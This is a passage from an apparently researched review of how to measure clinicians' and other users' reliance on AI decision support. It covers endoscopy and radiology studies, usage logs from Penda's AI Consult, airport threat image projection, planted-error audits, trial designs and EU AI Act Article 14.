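Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI was statistically significant. Their unadjusted rate was higher afterwards than at the start, but the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for differences between the endoscopists, some of whom did far fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the period with AI neither improved nor reduced skill.

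The Polish fall corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73. For all the Norwegian endoscopists together, the before-and-after odds ratio is 0.95 (confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11), so a fall that large is unlikely there. But the two studies counted different things, and the Norwegian measure leaves out most very small growths. If doctors stop looking for what the AI finds for them, they may first lose the habit of spotting these, because in an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI's benefit was concentrated in small adenomas, including those of 5 mm or less. The Norwegian trial also had no group without AI, and three of its inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

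A change in skill also changes the right level of reliance. Take a task with two possible answers and an AI that is right 80% of the time, and suppose that the user and the AI make their errors independently:

| User's accuracy alone | Share of disagreements in which the AI is right | Better policy in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 41% | Keep own answer |
| 75% | 57% | Follow the AI |

A doctor whose accuracy falls from 85% to 75% but who overrules the AI as often as before has become under-reliant. If the doctor starts following the AI more often, researchers who record only the switch rate might mistake a sensible response to declining skill for growing complacency. Similarly, a beginner who improves but keeps following the AI as often as before can become over-reliant. Long studies therefore need to measure unassisted accuracy repeatedly, as the Norwegian trial did before and after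 the AI period, so that researchers can judge whether people's reliance on the AI is appropriate to their current skill.

### What usage logs record

Penda's earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer pressed a button. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs of 258,106 visits over eight months of 2024. The share of visits in which officers used the tool rose from 4% to 47%. Officers rated 31% of its responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs up.

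Logs like these are easy to collect and cover everyone, but people can press a button without relying on the AI's advice. In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) distinguish the decision to consult an AI from the decision to accept its advice. They interviewed 16 people about AI in journalism, law, medicine and the public sector. One said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. A lawyer who avoids it for that reason may not doubt its accuracy.

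For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which an officer had pressed the button. In 62% of them, the officer changed nothing in response to the advice. The officer had chosen the longest form of advice in all of these visits. By September 2024 most officers preferred a short summary, so the figure may not describe typical use.

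Officers told Obong'o and colleagues that they used the tool mainly for difficult or unclear cases. Comparing visits with and without the tool is therefore misleading, because the visits with it were probably harder to begin with. This pattern of use also limits how much the tool can help, since an officer who is confidently wrong about a case that looks easy has no reason to ask. Obong'o and colleagues recommend looking for alternatives to advice on request, and Penda's later version checks every visit automatically.

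### How responses to alerts changed

The automatic version produced more informative logs. For every visit, Penda could see whether the tool's last signal was still red, meaning that the officer had not resolved the problem well enough to meet the tool's threshold. The tool also ran silently during visits with officers who had no access to it, so researchers knew which alerts those officers would have seen.

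At first, officers with the tool left 35–40% of visits in red, about the same as officers who never saw an alert. By the end of Korom and colleagues' study, less than three months later, the rate had fallen to 20% among officers with the tool and was still 40% among the others. Because the rate fell only among officers with the tool, a general improvement at the clinics can't explain the change. But while officers were gaining experience with the tool, Penda also made it faster and adjusted the threshold for alerts. Senior colleagues coached officers, and each officer learned their own rate and how it ranked among their peers. The study doesn't show how much officers would have changed if Penda had just left them to use the tool.

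The rate of visits left in red measures compliance. It falls when officers accept good advice, but also when they accept bad advice or learn which wording turns the signal green. The officers who complied most had reached 0% by the end. Whether they complied too much depends on how good the alerts were, which Korom and colleagues checked by comparing the tool's last signal with the independent doctors' ratings.

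| Last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with an error in tests ordered | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 29% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 33% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 31% | 34% |

The colours are informative for diagnosis and treatment but almost uninformative for tests. An officer with well-calibrated trust would therefore take a red signal about treatment seriously and give much less weight to one about tests. Lee and See call this kind of distinction functional specificity. A green signal does not reliably mean that a treatment plan is correct, since a third of the plans with one contained an error. The logs show how often officers gave in to red alerts, but not whether they stopped checking their own work when they saw green.

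Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the tool's first signal was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the other officers. Korom and colleagues interpret this as learning, and they may well be right. But the officers' first answers had moved towards the AI's, as users' had in the credit-rating experiments, and a log can't show whether a decision is better or only closer to the AI's.

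In the 2026 trial, the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the officer's response to each. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. At most 82 of these involved advice that the panel rated neutral or unsafe, and at most 195 were cases of full compliance. That leaves at least 439 cases in which officers failed, without justification in the panel's view, to follow sound advice fully. Under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance, at least for these alerts. However, the panel had only the records, while the officers had seen the patients, so officers may have had good reasons for some of the responses the panel considered unjustified.

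The safety review of the earlier, on-request version seems to show the opposite. Officers acted at least partly on 67 of 115 harmful recommendations (58%) but on only 22% of the beneficial ones. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that officers were much more likely to follow bad advice than good.

The comparison is probably unfair to the officers. When the reviewers re-examined the most serious cases, they found many in which the model had not flagged a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer who then changed nothing was counted as following harmful advice, while one who changed nothing after beneficial advice was counted as rejecting it. An officer who never read the advice would therefore appear to follow some of the harmful recommendations and none of the beneficial ones. Experiments have the same problem when they count agreement as over-reliance. Counting only cases where the advice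 differed from the officer's original plan would avoid it.

### What users say after years of use

Interviews can cover much longer periods than most experiments. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 Thai radiologists who had each used AI to help read chest X-rays for four years. They read about 31 a day on average. One said they had learned what the AI often gets wrong and checked those findings again. Another said they knew which findings it was good or weak at. If these accounts are accurate, years of use had taught these radiologists to trust the AI more on some findings than on others, which people have little time to learn in a single-session study.

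But nobody tested whether the radiologists were right about the AI's weaknesses. They could only have learned about the errors they noticed, and the experiments on unmarked cancers suggest that people easily overlook abnormalities the AI has missed. One radiologist described rechecking a spot if the AI flags something they hadn't seen, which is a good habit but can't help them find abnormalities the AI doesn't flag.

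*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), part of Kahr's research, reports interviews with logistics planners about several years of work with an AI planning system. The planners came to trust the system although they could clearly describe its faults. Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted their trust by making it harder for them to understand and control. Their caution after a change makes sense because their experience was with the old version, and its past successes are weaker evidence about the new one.

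The planners also overrode correct decisions by the AI to protect their colleagues' well-being. Under every measure of appropriate reliance based on the AI's correctness, these overrides count as under-reliance. But a planner who knows that a driver is exhausted can agree that the AI chose the most efficient route and still be right to change it, because the driver's well-being matters too. Benk and Sokol's objection about the hiker applies here in a real workplace. A log would show only that the planner rejected good advice, so researchers would have to ask the planner why.

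## What long and live studies miss, and designs that recover it

Many gaps in live studies exist because nobody collected a particular piece of information at the time. Researchers can often collect it by adding a little measurement to ordinary work, though some of these additions take users' time or change their behavior.

### What the user would have decided alone

Suppose a log shows that users' final answers match the AI's in 90% of cases. If they would have given the same answer alone in 85% of cases, they switched in 5 of every 15 disagreements, or 33%. If they would have agreed alone in only 60% of cases, they switched in 30 of every 40 disagreements, or 75%. Provided that nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares:

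Switch rate = (final agreement − initial agreement) ÷ (1 − initial agreement)

Researchers can estimate initial agreement by asking users for a first answer in a random sample of cases, before the software shows the AI's advice. Users should not know in advance which cases are in the sample.

Asking users for their own answer before they see the AI's can make them more or less willing to follow the AI. Researchers can measure this effect by asking in only a random sample of cases. Suppose users initially agree with the AI in 80% of the sampled cases, and their final answers match the AI's in 86% of the sampled cases and 90% of the rest. Asking has then lowered final agreement by 4 percentage points. The switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements where users adopt the AI's answer, is 6/20, or 30%, when users answer first and about 10/20, or 50%, when they don't, and the 50% better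 describes ordinary work.

That estimate depends on users putting as much effort into a first answer as they would into a decision without AI. If they answer carelessly because they know advice is coming, they will probably disagree with a good AI more often, and the estimated switch rate will be too high. The sample also has to be large. With 1,000 sampled cases, the uncertainty in initial agreement alone means the 50% figure could range from about 43% to 56%. With 100 cases, the range is about 18% to 64%.

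In a long study, users' first answers may also drift towards the AI's, as they did in the credit-rating experiments. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Vicente and colleagues with medical trainees. Those who had received AI advice reproduced the AI's systematic bias in later decisions made without the AI, although they were slightly more accurate on cases of the kind it had got right. The paper argues that a before-and-after comparison generally can't isolate such an effect, because people also change with practice and time. Researchers need a parallel group with a different history, such as people who did the same work without AI.

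First answers are harder to collect when people use a chatbot. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* points out that a conversation has no single moment when the user accepts or rejects advice, and that a chatbot can influence how someone frames a problem as well as what they conclude. It suggests comparing the user's draft with the final text, tracking the chatbot's influence turn by turn, and recording whether users open the sources it cites. These records show how much people took from the chatbot and whether they checked it, but someone still has to judge whether what they took was right.

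### Finding out who was right

When the correct answer is late or missing, a hospital can compare the AI's output with the radiologist's final report. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* describes this as a way to monitor an AI continuously, but notes that labels taken from these reports may be weaker than those in the original validation studies.

Using people's final decisions to judge whether the AI was right is circular when measuring over-reliance, because those decisions may have followed its wrong advice. Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of scans. Radiologists would have read all of these scans correctly alone, but they follow the wrong advice on 60% of them. If they also accept all the right advice, their reports contradict the AI on only 4% of scans, so it appears to be 96% accurate. If they followed all the wrong advice, it would appear to be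 100% accurate.

A better method is for experts to review a random sample of decisions without seeing the AI's answer or the user's. The sample must include cases where the final answer matched the AI's, because those cases include every wrong suggestion that a user accepted. An audit that covers only disagreements can find good advice that users rejected, but it will miss over-reliance.

Suppose users make 10,000 decisions, and 9,500 of their final answers match the AI's. Experts review 100 of these and 100 of the other 500:

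| Final answer | Decisions | Reviewed | Wrong answers found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the AI's | 9,500 | 100 | 2 | 190 |
| Differs from the AI's | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |

Almost half of the estimated errors are in the group where the experts found only two. The 95% confidence interval for that group's estimate of 190 runs from about 23 to 670, so the experts would need to review many more of the matching answers to narrow it. Researchers would also need some answers that users gave before seeing the AI's advice, because users would have made some of these mistakes without the AI.

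Expert reviewers often disagree, as the doctors who rated Penda's notes did. Adding reviewers reduces the effect of individual mistakes but can't reveal a symptom that nobody wrote down. For mammograms, waiting two years for follow-up tests gives a more reliable answer than expert review, but by then the hospital may have replaced the AI.

### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have a similar problem, because real bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that airports learn little from ordinary screening about how often security officers miss them. Many airports therefore use seeded cases. Software called *threat image projection* adds an X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag, or shows a prerecorded image of a whole bag with a threat inside.

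*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015) sets out how this must work. In the version that applied in the UK in January 2023, the system must not signal that a fake image is coming. After the officer responds or fails to respond, a message reveals the fake. The system must be able to store each officer's results for at least 12 months. If it uses prerecorded bags, officers must not be able to see the real luggage, because they would notice the mismatch.

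According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), airports use fake threats to make targets less rare, give officers feedback and measure their performance. At many airports, officers whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

At the airport in the study, officers found 88% of the fake threats. But when 51 of the officers rated a sample of 600 images, they judged about 34% to be unrealistic. Sometimes the threat seemed to pass through another object, and sometimes it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These faults affected 65% of the images with a threat among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those with a threat in a bag.

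Riz à Porta and colleagues expect unrealistic threats to be easier to spot, so the 88% is probably higher than the share of real threats officers would find. The scores are more useful for comparing officers, since officers who find more fake threats also do better on a certification test.

The fakes also change the behaviour they measure. They make threats more common, which should reduce the prevalence effect. If an airport stopped using them, its officers might become less vigilant, and it would no longer have the scores to show this.

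### Planting wrong advice

To measure over-reliance, a hospital would have to plant wrong advice, much as airport screening software plants targets. It could take an old case whose correct answer is known but which its AI gets wrong, give the case a fictitious identity and add it to the normal queue. The user would then see an error that the AI really makes, and no patient would be waiting for the result.

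Attaching deliberately wrong advice to a current patient's scan would be much harder to justify. Even if the software were set up to reveal the error immediately afterwards, a user might already have acted on the advice, or the message might fail to appear.

Planting old cases is safer but laborious. Evans and colleagues, who planted mammograms to study rare cancers, needed ethics approval and the radiologists' written consent. They also had to create matching histories and records, and keep the fake cases out of official reports. They found the process challenging but suggested that a routine version could become part of a hospital's quality audits. They couldn't control who read which case, so they analysed the 14 radiologists as if they were one reader. To score individuals, a hospital would have to send cases to particular people.

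Suppose a radiologist reads 6,000 examinations a year and the AI is wrong on 1% of them, or 60. Planting one error every two weeks adds 26 a year and raises the error rate to only about 1.4%. Twenty radiologists would see 520 planted errors a year. If they would have made the same mistake without the AI in half of these cases, about 260 remain for measuring over-reliance. That is enough to estimate an over-reliance rate of 30% to within roughly 10 percentage points, after allowing for correlation among each radiologist's decisions (*ρ* = 0.2). Comparing two displays would take several years or many more radiologists.

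The hospital also has to decide what to tell users afterwards. If it reveals only planted errors, users may think the AI is worse than it is. It could reduce this risk by explaining that the error was planted, reporting the AI's actual record, and planting some cases with correct advice, which would also help measure under-reliance. As at airports, users may recognise some of the planted cases, so researchers should ask them to report any suspicions and check how often those suspicions are correct.

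The method suits work in which people judge images or documents. It wouldn't work for a clinical officer who examines patients in person, because the officer would see that a fictitious case had no patient.

### When users leave the study

People who dislike a tool are often the first to stop using it, which can make average trust rise even if nobody's opinion changes. Suppose 100 users rate their trust on a scale from 1 to 7. Half give it a 6 and half a 3, so the average is 4.5. If 30 of those who gave it a 3 then leave, the average among the remaining 70 people is:

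(50 × 6 + 20 × 3) ÷ 70 = 5.1

Comparing the same people at both times removes this illusion, because the 70 who stayed also averaged 5.1 at the start. But researchers can't tell from their ratings what happened to the 30 who left. The final average for the original group would be 3.9 if all 30 had ended at 1, and 5.7 if they had all ended at 7. Without more information, researchers can't tell whether average trust rose or fell.

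Researchers can narrow this range by asking people why they left, or by paying them to answer a final questionnaire even if they have stopped using the tool. In the study of gig drivers, a few answers from the 17 who dropped out could have shown whether lost trust was a common reason for stopping.

Leaving also distorts measures of behaviour. If a log includes only decisions for which people consulted the AI, sceptics who stop consulting it drop out of the log and the acceptance rate rises. Researchers should count every decision in which someone could have used the AI, including those in which they ignored it. In a randomised study, they should analyse everyone in the group they were assigned to. Otherwise, a display that drives sceptics away may seem to increase trust.

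### When the AI changes

A new version of an AI can change how people should rely on it. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* describes an update to a commercial breast-screening AI that substantially changed the share of women the AI would have called back. Users had to adjust the AI's threshold to keep its accuracy acceptable.

Suppose users' switch rate rises from 50% to 70% during a study. The users may have become complacent, or an update may have made the AI right more often when it disagreed with them. To tell which happened, researchers need to know which version gave each piece of advice and how accurate each version was.

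The simplest solution is to freeze the AI for the length of the study. This may be impossible if the supplier controls updates, or wrong if an update fixes a dangerous fault. In those cases, researchers should record the AI version with every decision and run each new version on the same set of cases with known answers. They also need recent local cases, because scanners and patients change too.

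Overall accuracy isn't enough, because an update can change which kinds of abnormalities the AI misses without changing the total. Suppose the old version missed 20 masses and 5 clusters of calcium deposits in a test set, and the new one misses 5 masses and 20 clusters. Both miss 25 abnormalities, but a radiologist who has learned to double-check for masses will now be checking for the less common error.

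*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out DECIDE-AI, a checklist for reporting the first small studies of medical AI in live use. The experts who agreed on the checklist had mixed opinions on whether developers should improve an AI while researchers are still studying it. Changes during a large comparative trial can make the results impossible to interpret unless the researchers planned for them. In an early study, whose main purpose is seldom to prove that the AI works, careful changes can help fit it to its users. DECIDE-AI therefore asks researchers to report each modification, when they made it and how the results changed afterwards.

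### Shared habits and the effect of being watched

If half the staff at a clinic have an AI, they may tell colleagues who don't have it what it usually flags. Those colleagues may then start checking for the same things, which would make the difference between the groups smaller than the AI's real effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by randomly assigning whole clinics to have the AI or not.

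This design gives less precise estimates because decisions within a clinic tend to be alike. With 12 clinics, 100 decisions in each and a modest correlation between decisions in the same clinic (*ρ* = 0.05), the 1,200 decisions provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. Adding clinics improves precision much more than adding decisions at the same clinics.

If every clinic will eventually get the AI, researchers can randomise the order. In a *stepped roll-out*, three of the 12 clinics might start in the first month, three more in the second, and so on. In the second month, six clinics have the AI and six don't. If a national training course improves care that month, it should affect both groups. But because clinics have the AI only in their later months, researchers have to separate its effect from general changes over time.

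A stepped roll-out can also help to show whether staff become less careful the longer they use the AI, which most live studies leave open. At the end of the fourth month, every clinic has the AI, but three have used it for four months and three for only one. The starting order was random, so if staff at the early clinics miss more planted errors than staff at the late ones, longer use is probably the reason. With so few clinics, though, only a large difference would be convincing.

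People may also work more carefully because they know researchers are watching. An observer in the room makes this hard to forget. Software can record how long someone looks at an image, or whether they zoom in, without interrupting them, though staff should still know what it records. Researchers can start recording well before the comparison begins to give people time to get used to it.

Such records can be ambiguous. If the average time that radiologists spend on an image falls from 40 seconds to 20, they may be checking less or may have become more skilled. Planting errors would help distinguish these explanations, since radiologists who have only become faster should still catch them.

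### Testing one feature at a time

Hospitals often introduce an AI together with training, new rules and a new display, so a change in reliance could come from any of these. Researchers can isolate the effect of one feature by randomising it for each decision. For example, the software could show the AI's confidence on a random half of cases and hide it on the rest.

Each user then provides data for both displays, on the same days and with the same version of the AI. The earlier sample-size example, with clustering, required about 810 wrong-advice decisions per display, but about 230 would be enough if every user saw both displays equally often, because each person's general tendency to accept advice would cancel out.

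The method works only if the effect of a feature ends with the case on which it appears. Suppose the software warns users about dense breast tissue on a random half of the images that show it. Users may take the absence of a warning as reassurance and check the other half less carefully than if warnings didn't exist, which would make the warning seem more useful than it is. If the warnings instead teach users to be careful with all dense tissue, their behaviour will improve on both halves and the warning will seem useless.

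Randomising over a longer period or a larger group reduces these problems but requires more data:

| What researchers randomise | Suitable for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Small changes to the display | One case affects how users handle the next |
| Each user's week | Features that take a few days to get used to | Habits last into the following week |
| Each user | Training, or features that work through learning | Colleagues copy one another |
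| Each clinic | A whole AI system and its rules | Too few clinics for a precise result |

### Evaluation in stages

No single study can include all these remedies, and starting with a large trial of an AI that nobody has tested locally would be reckless. A hospital can instead run its studies in stages and stop if a stage goes badly.

| Stage | Who sees the AI's output | What a good result can rule out | What remains unknown |
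|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Researchers only | Poor accuracy on local cases | Whether users will rely on it appropriately |
| Simulated use | Users, on prepared cases | A confusing display, or errors that few users catch | Behaviour when errors are rare and patients are real |
| Small supervised use | A few users, with a second check | Frequent serious failures | Rare harms, and whether results improve |
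| Randomised roll-out | Users or clinics chosen by chance | Other explanations for a change in results | What happens after the trial |
| Monitoring | All users | A large decline since the trial | The cause of any change |

During *silent running*, the AI analyses current cases but users don't see its output. Neither can influence the other, so researchers learn how accurate each is alone and how often they disagree. For the radiologist with 200 mammograms, this would reveal the 90% ceiling on what good use of the advice could achieve. The radiology societies similarly recommend calculating, before purchase, how many abnormalities the radiologist and the AI could find between them. This shows the potential gain, but users may achieve little of it.

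*Simulated use* can expose serious faults in the display without endangering anyone. If nearly all participants accept obviously wrong advice, the display needs to change before it is used in patient care.

DECIDE-AI is meant for the stage of *small supervised use*. Vasey and colleagues compare this stage to early drug trials, which check safety before a large trial tests whether the drug works. They argue that even thorough earlier testing won't reveal every problem people will have with the AI in live use. They consider a comparison group optional, because small studies usually can't show whether the AI improves results.

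Small studies are also weak evidence about rare harms. If no serious failure occurs in *n* independent decisions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). After 300 decisions without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, which would mean 300 serious failures a year in a hospital that makes 30,000 such decisions annually.

The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice and how their performance changed with experience, but it has no item on trust. The experts involved discussed adding one because users adjust their trust with experience, which affects the results, but they knew of no commonly accepted way to measure trust in clinical AI. A study can therefore follow the guideline in full without showing whether users trusted the AI the right amount.

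Vasey and colleagues also note that researchers need to know how trust develops to choose when a trial should start collecting data. If it starts on the first day, the results will partly reflect people who are still learning what the AI can do. A *randomised roll-out* could therefore allow a settling-in period, but researchers should still record any harm that occurs during it. They should also add first answers, planted errors and expert review at this stage, because random assignment lets them test whether the AI or its display caused any change in these measures. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, the SPIRIT-AI guidelines cover the plan for a trial, and the CONSORT-AI guidelines cover the report of its results, including how people interacted with the AI.

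*Monitoring* continues for as long as the hospital uses the AI. The radiology societies recommend re-evaluating an AI's performance at least once a year, and testing a new version locally because its benefits may not carry over. To track whether users still trust the AI the right amount, the hospital would also have to keep planting errors and collecting some first answers. A new version should go back to silent running for a while, especially if it makes different kinds of error.

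### What Article 14 asks for

The EU's AI Act will soon require some attention to over-reliance as part of human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes many uses in employment and education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them, "as appropriate and proportionate", to remain aware of automation bias, the possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

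These duties were originally due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.
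- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI embedded in products that EU safety legislation already covers, listed in Annex I.

Article 14 of the AI Act calls for awareness of automation bias but sets no limit on over-reliance and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, identifies difficulties in enforcing this duty. It also argues that, by focusing on providers, the Act does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn users about over-reliance, but their employer decides how many cases they must review in an hour.

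The experiments described earlier, in which people were told to be sceptical or trained in AI literacy, also suggest that awareness may not be enough. BMJ Future Health (2026) calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex AI systems. The EU's aviation rules are more demanding because they require threat-projection systems to record how each officer responds to fake threats. A hospital could similarly record how each clinician responds to planted AI errors, without waiting for the law to require it.
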